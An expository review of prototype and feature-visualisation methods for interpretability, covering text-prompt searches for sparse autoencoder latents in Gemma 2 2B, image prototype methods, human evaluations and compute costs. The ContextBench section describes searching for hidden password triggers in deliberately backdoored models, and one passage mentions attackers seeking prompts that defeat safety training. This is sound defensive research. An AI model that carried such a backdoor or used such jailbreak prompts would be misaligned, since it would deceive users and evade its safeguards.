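ADAPT begins with beam search so that its later stages start from promising text instead of random tokens. It runs several separate beams and can insert tokens in the middle of a prompt as well as at the end. Inserting tokens in the middle helps because Cardoso and colleagues measure a latent's activation at the last token. If a latent responds only to one word, a search that can only append tokens will keep repeating that word, even if different text before it would raise the activation more.

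The second stage changes the prompts over 25 rounds. In each round, the program chooses with equal probability between gradient-guided token swaps and replacements sampled from the language model's predictions. The sampled replacements need no backward pass and can include good tokens that the gradient ranks low.

The prompts from each beam stay in their own group. The main test had three groups, and each always kept its two best prompts. The remaining places went to the prompts that most improved on their own group's previous best, and no group could take more than twice its proportional share. Without these rules, minor variations of one early success could fill the whole population.

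Cardoso and colleagues tested the methods on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small model that Google released in 2024. The selection included latents that are active often and rarely, for a single word and for many, and at one token or across a long passage. To compare latents with very different scales, they used the activation ratio:

activation ratio = activation of the optimised prompt / activation of the top dataset example

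If the dataset passage that activates a latent most strongly reaches 40 and the optimised prompt reaches 50, the ratio is 1.25. A ratio above 1 is easier to reach when the researchers have searched less text. Neuronpedia, the public website that supplied the dataset examples, lists 36,864 passages of 128 tokens for the autoencoder in layer 25. That is about 4.7 million tokens, roughly a hundredth of what Thompson and colleagues searched for their neuron.

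ADAPT achieved a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, than beam search on 84.0%, and than EPO on 78.6%. These figures don't depend on the choice of text collection, because each comes from comparing two prompts for the same latent. Among the older methods, GCG did best in the early layers, while beam search did slightly better in the last ones. GCG and beam search tended to fail on different latents, which helps explain why a combination did better than either.

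The comparison put EPO at a disadvantage relative to the other methods. It measured only activation, while much of EPO's optimisation goes towards making prompts fluent. EPO also ran for 50 rounds instead of the 300 that Thompson and colleagues used, and GCG's result was the best of six independent searches. The comparison of ADAPT with GCG is therefore more informative, although it covers only one model.

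The method can also search for text that activates two latents together. One latent in layer 25 is active for text about magnets, and another for text about the Marvel films. ADAPT found a prompt that activates both and ends "Stark magnet first unveiled as the", which refers to the Marvel character Tony Stark. The objective was an L0.1 norm, which for activations a and b is (a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10. Activations of 5 and 5 give 5,120, while 9 and 1 give about 3,260 and 10 and 0 give only 10, so text that activates only one latent scores much lower than text that activates both. The search failed for some pairs, particularly when the two latents needed different specific words at the same position.

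Other researchers have chosen different targets inside the model. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (Saini, Tang and Liu, 2026) adapts gradient ascent to find prompts that control traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user.

### How reliable the gradient is

Cardoso and colleagues also examined why GCG fails. For 50 latents, they took prompts from earlier searches and created 128 new candidates for each, half with GCG's shortlist and half by sampling from the language model's predictions. Tokens throughout GCG's shortlist were almost equally likely to improve the prompt, so the gradient's ranking of them is mostly noise. But the highest-ranked tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, so following the gradient occasionally produces a very good swap.

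Many of the sampled candidates raised the activation although the gradient had ranked them poorly, so GCG would miss them. The lowest-ranked ones were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. This supports ADAPT's use of two kinds of replacement.

Cardoso and colleagues ran a second experiment to measure how much GCG's results depend on chance. For 50 latents from the last three layers, chosen to include many difficult ones, they ran GCG three times from a passage written by a language model and three times from random tokens. The median gap between the best and worst results from the same start was 0.20 of the top dataset activation. For a latent with a top dataset activation of 50, three runs from the same start might therefore reach 30, 35 and 40.

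Starting the search from the written passage led to a higher best activation than starting from the random tokens in 62% of cases. These two starting prompts had produced the best and worst average results in the main test, so this figure may exaggerate the general difference between written and random starts. A weak prototype from one run is not good evidence that the latent has no clear concept, because the search may have failed.

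### ContextBench

EPO penalises prompts that are not fluent, on the assumption that fluent prompts make better prototypes. Thompson and colleagues argue that a search with no penalty will produce gibberish, because fluent text is a tiny fraction of all possible token sequences. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) add that fluent prompts are more likely to be interpretable and to represent a general pattern of inputs with the same effect. Their benchmark scores methods on fluency and the strength of the response.

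It has three kinds of task. The first is to produce text that activates a chosen latent, and covers 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The second is to write a new sentence in a short story so that the model predicts a different next word. The third is to find the hidden trigger in models that researchers have trained to behave differently when it appears. For most comparisons, Graham and colleagues count only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, because lower values often mean repetition and higher values mean gibberish.

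They also tested two extensions of EPO. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist has GPT-4o write variations of the current prompts and adds them to the population. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations and a random selection of the rest, and a second language model fills in the gaps with more natural text.

On the 102 Gemma latents with reported results, ordinary EPO beat the top dataset examples about 95% of the time. EPO-Assist beat ordinary EPO on 57% of latents, and EPO-Inpainting beat it on 60%. GPT-4o alone, given the dataset examples and a description of the latent, beat EPO on only 2.7%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might do better.

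Some optimised prompts corrected a misleading impression from the data. The top dataset examples for one latent suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but EPO and its extensions activated it more strongly with prompts that mention famous people from the past. For another latent, Neuronpedia's description misled GPT-4o, while the searches showed that the latent responds mostly to the number "1".

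Fluency did not prevent shortcuts in the story task. Graham and colleagues checked 20 of EPO's stories and found that it had simply inserted the target word in eight. In another case, where the target was "rash" in the sense of hasty, EPO made the word more likely by mentioning shingles. GPT-4o did better than EPO on 87.5% of the stories, so access to gradients helps less when the goal is a particular word rather than an internal activation.

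Hidden triggers were harder still to find. Graham and colleagues trained a model to answer science questions wrongly whenever its input contained a certain password. EPO recovered one-token passwords in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%, and neither recovered a password of two or three tokens. A search that changes one token at a time gets no signal until the whole password is in place. With another model, EPO failed to find the trigger when it maximised the probability of wrong answers. When it instead maximised activation along a direction that the researchers had trained to detect the trigger, its prompts produced the hidden behaviour almost every time. The researchers needed examples of the trigger to find that direction, so this method would not help someone who did not already know what to look for.

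### Whether fluent prompts are easier to interpret

EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of latents in ContextBench, but GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of latents in the test of ADAPT by Cardoso and colleagues. The results differ partly because ContextBench set a limit on cross-entropy, which excluded most of GCG's prompts from the comparison. GCG also worked on a single prompt in ContextBench but on six in the test of ADAPT. The choice between the methods therefore depends on whether fluency matters in a prototype.

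Cardoso and colleagues doubt the value of a fluency penalty. They first tested whether it might help the search by smoothing over local optima. They added it to GCG with λ set to 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, and found that stronger penalties led to lower activations. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) reports a similar result in a different task, the search for a prompt that has the same effect on a model's output as a given original. Adding a fluency penalty made the match worse.

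Three people, one of them an author, then rated prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). GCG's prompts received similar ratings with and without a penalty of λ = 1. Prompts with higher activation tended to receive higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.645 for GCG, and nearly all of GCG's prompts with an activation ratio above 1 were easy to interpret. ADAPT's prompts received significantly better ratings than those from either version of GCG.

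This is the most direct evidence in the dispute, but it has limits. The raters had already seen an explanation of each latent and its dataset examples, so they judged whether a prompt contained a known pattern. Someone trying to identify an unknown concept from a string of fragments might benefit more from fluent text. A penalty of λ = 1 is also weak for latents with large activations. If a latent's activation is around 100, reducing the cross-entropy from 9 to 4 offsets an activation loss of only 5. Thompson and colleagues warn that their own settings suit targets on the same scale as the cross-entropy.

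ADAPT also applies a fluency penalty, which increases during the search and can apply only to prompts above a chosen cross-entropy, and it takes many of its tokens from a language model's predictions. Its good ratings therefore do not show whether its prompts were easier to interpret because they activated the latents more strongly, because they were closer to natural text, or both.

Graham and colleagues confirmed that cross-entropy is a good measure of fluency. Five people rated 80 sentences from the story task, and the average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with low cross-entropy. They did not test whether the more fluent sentences made it easier to work out what caused the model's response.

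## How the prototypes of different methods compare

A prototype can activate a unit strongly, look like a real photograph and still mislead people about what the unit responds to. The ranking of methods therefore depends on what researchers measure. Most comparisons concern image models and use automatic scores, experiments with people, or both.

### What each measure favours

The simplest measure is the unit's activation. It shows that a prototype has some effect on the unit, but two images with the same activation can look completely different. Comparing the activations with those for real images is more informative. Görgün and colleagues compared prototypes for 90 inner neurons of ResNet-50 with the 50 ImageNet photographs that activated each neuron most. They calculated how often a neuron responded more to a randomly chosen prototype than to one of those photographs. This happened 31%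 of the time for Fourier optimisation, 26% for MACO and 56% for VITAL. Fourier optimisation and MACO both search for high activation, yet their prototypes usually activated the neuron less than those photographs did.

For a class neuron, researchers can also feed the prototype back into the network and check whether it predicts the right class. A low score for that class clearly indicates a problem, because the image must contain features that favour other classes. A high score is weaker evidence that the prototype is good, since the static images that fooled classifiers in 2014 would also have passed this test.

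A second model can provide a more independent check. CLIP, which was trained to match images with text, can be used to find which of the 1,000 ImageNet class names best fits a prototype. An image that only exploits a quirk of the original classifier is unlikely to match the right name. However, this test favours images that look like typical members of the class, so DiffExplainer's flowers for the "bee" neuron would fail, even though they revealed what the classifier relied on.

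Other scores measure realism. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a network's activations for a set of synthesised images with its activations for a set of real ones. A lower value means a closer match, but the result depends on which network supplies the activations. For prototypes of ConvNeXt, a large convolutional network, Görgün and colleagues found that MACO did better than Fourier optimisation with ResNet-50's activations (370 against 454), but slightly worse with ConvNeXt's own (63 against 60). Two other scores, QualiCLIP and NRQM, rate the quality of each image without comparing it to anything, so they measure nothing about the unit.

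None of these scores shows whether a prototype helps anyone understand the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, defines the usefulness of an explanation by how well people predict the model's behaviour:

utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | without explanation)

If people are right 60% of the time without any prototypes and 68% with them, the utility is 8 percentage points. Subtracting the first figure matters because people can often guess the answer from the test image alone. Asking people to rate how clear a prototype looks is easier, but a clear prototype can still be misleading.

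### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict the activations of inner channels of GoogLeNet. In each trial, participants saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it very little. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chose the one they thought activated the channel more. The example images were either synthesised by Fourier optimisation or photographs from ImageNet. In a control condition, participants saw no examples.

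Ten people took part in the main experiment. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthesised examples and 92% with real photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Without examples, they were close to chance, so both kinds helped. With real photographs, participants were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster on average. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that they worked better than the synthesised examples.

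A second experiment with 23 people used the same display and found a larger gap, 72% against 91%. With only one strongly activating example, the figures were about 65% and 73%. People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than others. Channels chosen for their clear prototypes were not significantly easier than random ones, so the result does not seem to come from an unlucky choice of channels.

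The test images were also real photographs, which may have favoured the real examples. Borowski and colleagues argue that an explanation should help people understand how a network responds to real inputs. That is a good reason to use real test images, but participants could still have chosen correctly by matching a snowy scene to other snowy scenes, without knowing whether the channel responds to snow or to the dogs in it. The test images also came from the extremes of the activation range, so the scores are probably higher than they would be with ordinary pairs of images.

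### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

The follow-up experiment removes most of this difficulty. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two copies of photographs that strongly activated a unit, and covered part of each copy with a plain square, 90 pixels wide. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy, and where it reduced it least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Both copies showed the same scene, so participants could not answer just by recognising it.

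Each group of 50 online participants saw nine examples of one kind or none. Participants were right in 68% of trials with synthesised examples, and in 66% to 67% with real photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the important patch. Those who saw no examples were still right in 60% of trials.

This directly tests the main argument for synthesised prototypes, that they separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. If they did this well, people should have predicted the effect of the square better with them than with photographs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two rules that used no examples, keeping the main object visible and covering the area with less variation, were each right in about 63% of trials. All the examples therefore helped people only a little with this task.

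Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the results, since two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better. They also repeated their earlier comparison online and again found that real examples were more useful for choosing between two different photographs. Still, a square of fixed size cannot always cover exactly the feature that matters. Results also varied greatly between units. People did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but were close to chance on most units.

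*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared several vision models in experiments with people, and found that units did not become easier to interpret with a larger model, more training data, a different architecture or a different training method. It tested individual units, so the result may not apply to sparse autoencoder latents.

### VITAL against earlier methods

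Görgün and colleagues compared newer methods using prototypes for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. These are their results for ResNet-50:

| Images | Recognised by ResNet-50 (%) | Recognised by CLIP (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier optimisation | 21.3 | 6.7 | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 59 |
| Real photographs | Not reported | 69.1 | Not reported |

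The real photographs were ones already classified correctly. VITAL came close to them, and it led the other methods by a large margin on all five networks tested. A network's recognition of its own prototypes proves little, as DeepInversion's results show. ResNet-50 recognised all the prototypes DeepInversion generated for it, but CLIP recognised fewer than a third of them. CLIP recognised only 10% of those generated for DenseNet-121, another convolutional network.

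CLIP's score has limits too. CLIP recognised 68.2% of VITAL's prototypes for one vision transformer, but only 64.8% of the real photographs. Prototypes can't be better examples of a class than its real members, so the score must partly reflect how obvious the class is in each picture. The score can also differ from human judgement. Görgün and colleagues found MACO's images easier to read at a higher resolution, yet CLIP's recognition of them fell from 12.9% to 1.6%.

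They then asked 58 people to judge prototypes in three tasks:

1. Given a class name, participants rated how well each prototype matched it, from 1 to 5.
2. Given real image patches that strongly activated an inner neuron, they rated how well each prototype matched the patches.
3. Given only a prototype, they described it in their own words. A language model then measured how similar the description was to the class name.

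VITAL received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods in the first two tasks. In the third, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher. The third task gives the most convincing evidence because participants did not know what the picture was meant to show, whereas participants in the first two tasks did, as did the people who rated ADAPT's prompts. The second task also favours VITAL by design, because VITAL's search makes prototypes resemble image patches of the kind used in that task.

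A separate test with 42 people used the task of Zimmermann and colleagues, with squares covering parts of photographs. For nine inner neurons, participants were right in 95.2% of cases with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with Fourier optimisation. For four class neurons, VITAL and DeepInversion both reached 100%. These results are useful support for VITAL because the task tests predictions instead of impressions. However, participants in the original experiment were right in only 68% of cases with Fourier optimisation, so the new questions were probably much easier. The test also had no group that saw no examples, so we cannot tell how much any of the prototypes helped.

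### EnergyDPS against MACO and DiffExplainer

Zhou and colleagues compared prototypes for 100 latents from DINOv3. They adjusted each method to reach a similar average activation (16.2 for EnergyDPS, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer). This prevents a method from producing attractive pictures that barely activate the latent.

Four people and two AI models saw sets of four images without knowing which method had produced them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was, from 1 (no visible shared concept) to 4 (very clear). The average human rating was 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. The individual ratings vary a great deal:

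| Rater | EnergyDPS | MACO | DiffExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.90 | 2.77 | 1.77 |
| Person 2 | 2.31 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| Person 3 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 2.24 |
| Person 4 | 2.73 | 2.31 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.90 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| Gemini | 3.09 | 2.57 | 1.90 |

All six raters preferred EnergyDPS to MACO, but the size of its lead depends mostly on Person 3, who gave almost every MACO set the lowest rating. The four human scores in the table average 2.88 for EnergyDPS and 2.02 for MACO, which differ slightly from the published averages. Without Person 3, the averages in the table become 2.65 and 2.35, and the gap shrinks from 0.86 to 0.30.

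The raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS than for the other methods. Agreement usefully supplements the ratings by showing that people saw the same thing, but it does not show that the latent responds to what they saw. If a diffusion model added a beach to every image, raters would be more likely to agree on "beach", whether or not the beach contributed to the activation.

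### Whether the gains come from the model or the prior

VITAL and EnergyDPS both use much more outside information than MACO does. Görgün and colleagues tested how much VITAL depends on its reference images by adding 5, 10 or 20 images of other classes to the usual 50 images of the class. With 20 added, CLIP's recognition of the prototypes fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, while ResNet-50 still recognised 99.9% of them. The network being explained was the same throughout, so the change in CLIP's score came entirely from the references.

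Another experiment by Görgün and colleagues suggests that some of what makes VITAL's class prototypes easy to recognise is irrelevant to the classifier. For "agaric", a type of mushroom, VITAL's usual method produces an image of a whole mushroom. When they weighted the activations by their relevance to the class neuron, only the cap and the colour of the spores remained. They acknowledge a trade-off, because people recognise an object more easily when they can see all of it, but the classifier may use only a part. The whole mushroom would probably score better with CLIP and human raters, but the cap alone may be the more faithful prototype.

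The evidence for EnergyDPS is mixed. When Zhou and colleagues tested it with a diffusion model trained only on faces, it averaged 0.48 on QualiCLIP and 6.7 on NRQM, against 0.42 and 4.5 for MACO. Such a diffusion model is unlikely to be a good guide to the latents of a general vision model, so the higher scores seem to reflect the visual quality that a diffusion model gives to any image.

Another comparison suggests that the clarity of the images depends on the unit, not only on the diffusion model. Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS, with the same diffusion model, to make images for 100 latents and 100 neurons. GPT-5.4 gave the latents an average clarity rating of 2.90 and the neurons 2.24. It rated 74% of the latents above 2.5, but only 28% of the neurons. These ratings come from a single AI rater, and they do not show that the concepts it identified were the right ones.

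The most direct test would be to keep the prior fixed and change the model in a known way, as Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues did by training on cut-up and blurred pictures.

Neither team asked people to compare its prototypes with the strongest real examples. The 58-person study used real patches as the standard for judging inner neurons, but participants did not rate how well those patches worked on their own. Zhou and colleagues displayed the top four photographs for some latents but did not include them in the ratings. Real photographs were the best examples in Borowski and colleagues' experiment and did as well as any other examples in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment. The results for VITAL and EnergyDPS therefore show progress over earlier synthesised prototypes, but not that either method is more useful than searching a dataset.

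### Whether prototypes follow the same paths as photographs

People's judgements cannot reveal whether a network processes a prototype in the way it processes a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, propose a check for this. Photographs of cats should activate many of the same inner units, because most of them show paws, whiskers and fur. A good prototype for "cat" should activate those units too. The check makes three comparisons in each layer:

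- The similarity between activations for two photographs of the same class, which is the most that a prototype could be expected to reach.
- The similarity for photographs of different classes, which shows how much any two photographs have in common.
- The similarity between a prototype and photographs of its class.

Ordinary networks processed the prototypes along largely different paths from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that such prototypes do not explain how a network processes natural images. They also found that someone with access to a network can change its prototypes while leaving its behaviour on real images almost the same.

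The check is strict, because a prototype could show the right concept in an exaggerated form, as a cartoon of a cat does, and still activate different units from a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues regard such images as useful for studying what parts of a network do. But the result weakens the assumption that whatever activates a unit in a synthesised image also activates it in ordinary use.

Newer methods might do better, although passing the check would prove less for some of them, such as VITAL, whose search already aims for activations like those of real images. Görgün and colleagues plotted late-layer activations for five breeds of dog. The Fourier prototypes for all five gathered at one point, far from any photograph, while those from VITAL and DeepInversion fell among photographs of the right breed. Even so, Görgün and colleagues found it hard to recognise a dog in DeepInversion's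 images.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that prototypes can be guaranteed reliable only for a very small set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general. Someone must already know a lot about a network before its prototypes can support firm conclusions about its behaviour.

Two units can have the same prototype even if they respond to real data in opposite ways. Suppose each unit takes one number, x, as its input, real data lie between 0 and 1, and the search can try anything from 0 to 10. Unit A's activation equals x everywhere. Unit B's activation is 1 − x between 0 and 1, and then rises steadily to 10 at x = 10. The prototype for both units is x = 10. Someone who knew that a unit was linear could rule out B's behaviour, but the prototype alone does not show whether a unit is linear.

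Limiting the search to numbers between 0 and 1 would distinguish A from B, which is a good argument for priors. But a prototype would still show only where the activation is highest. A third unit with its highest peak at 1 and a slightly lower one at 0.2 would have the same prototype as A.

### A test with pathologists

Pathology is a demanding test for prototypes, because the differences between classes are subtle and few people can judge them. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on top of UNI, a large vision transformer for images of stained tissue. The classifier distinguished nine classes of colorectal tissue with 92% accuracy. They computed prototypes for each class by optimising images in Fourier space for 8,192 steps to maximise the class's score.

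Four pathologists labelled real scans and prototypes independently. Gustav and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the proportion of pairs of labels that agree, and Pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Kappa was 0.75 for the scans and 0.31 for the prototypes. If all nine labels were equally common, these values would mean that two pathologists agreed on about 78% of scans but only 39% of prototypes.

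Some tissues remained recognisable. Prototypes for fat showed large empty spaces separated by thin walls, and those for lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, showed dense clusters of small nuclei. The pathologists had more trouble telling smooth muscle from the connective tissue around tumours. For prototypes of eleven types of cancer, they reached almost no consensus on the exact type and sometimes labelled lymphoma as sarcoma.

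Gustav and colleagues attribute much of the ambiguity to real overlap between the classes, since experts also disagreed more about scans of closely related cancers. This is plausible for the cancer types, but it does not explain the fall from 0.75 to 0.31 for colorectal tissue, where the same pathologists usually agreed on real scans of those classes.

They also made activation atlases, which start from real image patches. The program groups patches with similar activations in a middle layer, averages the activations in each group, and searches for an image that reproduces the average. For colorectal tissue, the pathologists' agreement was 0.58 on these images and 0.31 on class prototypes. This fits VITAL's good results, since both methods optimise towards activations that real images produce instead of the highest possible score. The comparison is only suggestive, because atlas images and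 class prototypes represent different things. Agreement on the atlas images also fell with finer labels, from 0.82 for a few broad cancer groups to 0.11 for all eleven types.

Gustav and colleagues tested whether automatic measures could replace the pathologists in labelling the atlas images, and found that none could do so fully. Labels based on how much each group of activations contributed to a class score agreed with the pathologists about as well as the pathologists agreed with one another, at least when the classes were easy to tell apart. Measures of visual similarity gave mixed results, depending on the network used to compare the images. A distance that assumes normally distributed activations agreed with the pathologists hardly better than chance.

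## What a prototype costs as models and inputs grow

Gustav and colleagues ran 8,192 optimisation steps for each class prototype, which is practical for nine kinds of tissue. The sparse autoencoders for one small language model can supply more than 400,000 latents, and running a separate search for each one takes thousands of hours of computing in total. Running the model once over a large collection of real data can take far less computing, but only if the results are used for many units.

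### Counting operations

The total cost of a set of searches is:

cost = units × restarts × steps × (forward pass + backward pass)

Restarts are repeated searches for the same unit from different starting points. Thompson and colleagues ran 60 of them for one neuron. The number of steps varies even more between methods. Fel and colleagues used 256 steps for MACO, *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 for most of its images, and Yin and colleagues used 20,000 for DeepInversion on ImageNet networks.

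A transformer's number of parameters gives a good estimate of the computation in each pass. Most of the work is multiplying the list of numbers that represents each token by matrices of weights. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations. *Transformer Math*, a guide from the open research group EleutherAI, puts the backward pass during training at twice that, or 4 × parameters × tokens.

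A prototype search needs only half of that backward pass, because the weights stay fixed. Suppose a layer computes z = Wx, where x is its input and W its weights, and the backward pass has already reached z with the gradient ∇z. As *OptPipe* (2025) explains, training then requires two products:

gradient for the input = Wᵀ∇z

gradient for the weights = ∇z xᵀ

The gradient with respect to a layer's input continues the backward pass to the layer below. The gradient with respect to its weights is used only to update them, so a search can skip it. Computing either gradient takes as many operations as the forward product Wx, according to *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (2024). One step of a search therefore takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations for the forward pass and the same for the backward pass, or 4 × parameters × tokens in all.

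This leaves out attention, the part of a transformer that compares every token with every other token. The computation it needs grows with the square of the number of tokens. A set of study notes, also titled *Transformer Math*, puts it at 12 × tokens² × width operations per layer for both passes, where width is the number of values representing each token. Fixing the weights does not reduce this term, because attention multiplies activations by other activations and the search needs gradients for both.

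The formula changes for some searches. If the unit is in a middle layer, the program can stop the forward pass there, which saves about half the computation when the layer is halfway up. If the method uses a generator or a diffusion model, the total also includes the passes through that network. Searches for text usually take more computation per step, because the program also has to test candidate changes. With 32 candidates for each prompt, as in ADAPT, a gradient-guided step takes one forward and backward pass and then 32 more forward passes. The total is 68 × parameters × tokens, 17 times the computation of a step that only follows the gradient.

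### Larger images and larger models

A vision transformer treats each patch of an image, usually 16 by 16 pixels, as a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 14 rows of 14 patches. One extra token collects information about the whole image, which brings the total to 197 tokens. Doubling each side to 448 pixels doubles both the rows and the patches in each row, so the total becomes 785.

ViT-L/16, one of the networks in Görgün and colleagues' comparison, has about 304 million parameters, 24 layers and a width of 1,024. A search of 2,000 steps at the lower resolution needs 2,000 × 4 × 304 million × 197 ≈ 480 trillion operations, not counting attention. The table gives all figures in trillions of operations.

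| | 224 pixels | 448 pixels | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 197 | 785 | 4.0 times |
| Operations before attention | 479 | 1,909 | 4.0 times |
| Attention | 23 | 363 | 15.9 times |
| Total | 502 | 2,273 | 4.5 times |

Attention adds 5% to the computation for images 224 pixels on a side and 19% at 448 pixels. At 1,024 pixels, it would take as much computation as the rest of the network. Convolutional networks have no attention term, but their computation also roughly quadruples when the side doubles, because they apply their filters at four times as many positions.

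These figures depend on the size of the image the network processes, which may be smaller than the prototype. MACO cuts crops from the prototype and resizes them to the network's usual input size. Görgün and colleagues made MACO images at 224 and 1,024 pixels and reported run times of 23 to 28 seconds, depending on the settings. If the shortest time was for the smaller image and the longest for the larger, an image with 21 times as many pixels took only about a fifth longer.

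VITAL has a further cost because it sorts the activations in each channel. Görgün and colleagues give the time for this as proportional to:

reference images × layers × channels × P log P

where P is the number of positions in a channel. Doubling the side of a 56 by 56 channel raises P log P by a factor of about 4.7, slightly more than the number of positions. When VITAL weights features by relevance, it also needs another backward pass.

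A larger model needs more computation for each search and usually has more units to search for. If a transformer doubles in width, each layer has about four times as many parameters and twice as many neurons. Searching for a prototype of every neuron then takes about eight times as much computation, even if the number of steps per search stays the same. Doubling the number of layers doubles both the parameters and the neurons, so the total computation quadruples.

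### Memory and waiting time

A GPU can run out of memory well before the number of operations becomes a problem. The backward pass uses activations from the forward pass, so the program has to keep each layer's activations in memory until the backward pass reaches that layer. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025) notes that this memory grows with the depth and width of the network and with the batch size.

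Fixed weights also save a little memory. Of the two products above, only the gradient for the weights uses the layer's input x, so the program can discard x if nothing else uses it. It must still keep the inputs to each nonlinear function, because the function's slope depends on them. It also keeps the results of the attention comparisons, unless the software recomputes them during the backward pass.

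For ViT-L/16 with four bytes per number, the inputs to the main nonlinear functions take about 77 megabytes per image at 224 pixels, and the attention comparisons take about 60. At 448 pixels, they take 309 and 947 megabytes. A batch of 64 images would need about 80 gigabytes for these values alone, compared with 9 gigabytes at 224 pixels. That would fill an 80-gigabyte H100, a GPU that many AI researchers use.

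The steps of one search have to run one after another, however many GPUs are available, because each step needs the gradient at the image that the previous step produced. Within each step, the backward pass also has to wait for the forward pass. Splitting the network across several GPUs may still shorten each step of a 2,000-step search.

Searches for different units are independent, so they can run in parallel. Yin and colleagues used DeepInversion to generate images in batches of 1,216 on eight older GPUs (V100s). Each batch took two hours to run 20,000 steps. That is only about 47 seconds of GPU time per image, but no image was finished until the two hours were over.

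Running searches in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the total GPU time, which grows in proportion to the number of images. Yin and colleagues report that producing 215,000 ImageNet-sized images took about 2,800 GPU-hours, or 22 hours on 128 GPUs.

### Measured run times

Görgün and colleagues report that a VITAL prototype of a class neuron took about 40 seconds, using 50 reference images and five layers. An inner neuron took 2 to 3 minutes with four layers. Both times include computing the distributions of the reference activations. DeepInversion took 1 to 3 minutes. Görgün and colleagues do not give the GPU or the number of steps alongside these times, so the figures are more useful for comparing the methods with each other than with results from other papers.

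The inner neuron took longer even though its prototype can be optimised without running the layers above it, probably because of the relevance scores and the search for suitable reference patches. At 40 seconds each, one prototype for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about 11 hours. Görgün and colleagues made three per class, which would take about 33 hours per network.

Zhou and colleagues timed four methods on latents of DINOv3, using one H100 and the settings from their main experiments. The table gives peak memory in mebibytes (MiB), which are slightly larger than megabytes.

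| Method | Seconds per image | Peak memory (MiB) | Networks it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 48 | 7,765 | Vision model |
| EnergyDPS | 96 | 14,567 | Diffusion model and vision model |
| DiffExplainer | 217 | 26,471 | Text encoder, diffusion model and vision model |
| Dataset search | 4,252 | 3,865 | Vision model, forward only |

The memory figures fit the explanation above. Dataset search processed 32 images at a time but used half as much memory as MACO, because it needs no backward pass. EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer used more memory than MACO because the gradient has to pass back through every network listed for them.

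MACO's 48 seconds covers 1,000 steps, whereas Fel and colleagues used 256. If each step takes the same time, 256 steps would take about 12 seconds, and MACO would be eight times as fast as EnergyDPS instead of twice as fast. Zhou and colleagues describe the extra time for EnergyDPS as moderate, but that depends on how many steps MACO needs. These times are also for a single image. The raters in Zhou and colleagues' study saw four images for each latent, and making four with EnergyDPS one after another would take more than six minutes.

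For text, Cardoso and colleagues report that each optimisation run took about 80 seconds under good conditions on an A40, a slower GPU than the H100. ADAPT's prompts in this test were only 10 tokens long. The researchers ruled out methods that query another large language model or train a new one for each search. They argue that attackers can justify hours of computing to find one prompt that defeats a model's safety training, because it may work in many situations. A prototype describes only one latent, so the search for it has to be quick.

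These times are longer than the number of operations alone would suggest. A GPU that sustained 100 trillion operations per second would finish the ViT-L/16 search in about 5 seconds at 224 pixels and 23 seconds at 448. Most GPUs only approach their full speed on large batches, but a search for one prototype often works on one or a few images at a time.

### Searching for every latent or reading a corpus once

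The autoencoders that Cardoso and colleagues used have 16,384 latents for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, or 425,984 in total. At 80 seconds each, one search per latent would take about 9,500 GPU-hours, which is 13 months on one GPU or about four days on 100. Three restarts would triple the total unless the searches shared a GPU efficiently.

The alternative is to run the model once over a large corpus of text. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues did this in *Circuit Insights* (2025) for transcoder latents, including those of Gemma 2 2B. One forward pass over 24 million tokens covered all layers and took about 5 GPU-hours on an A100. Because few latents are active for any one token, the saved activations took up only about 12 gigabytes per layer.

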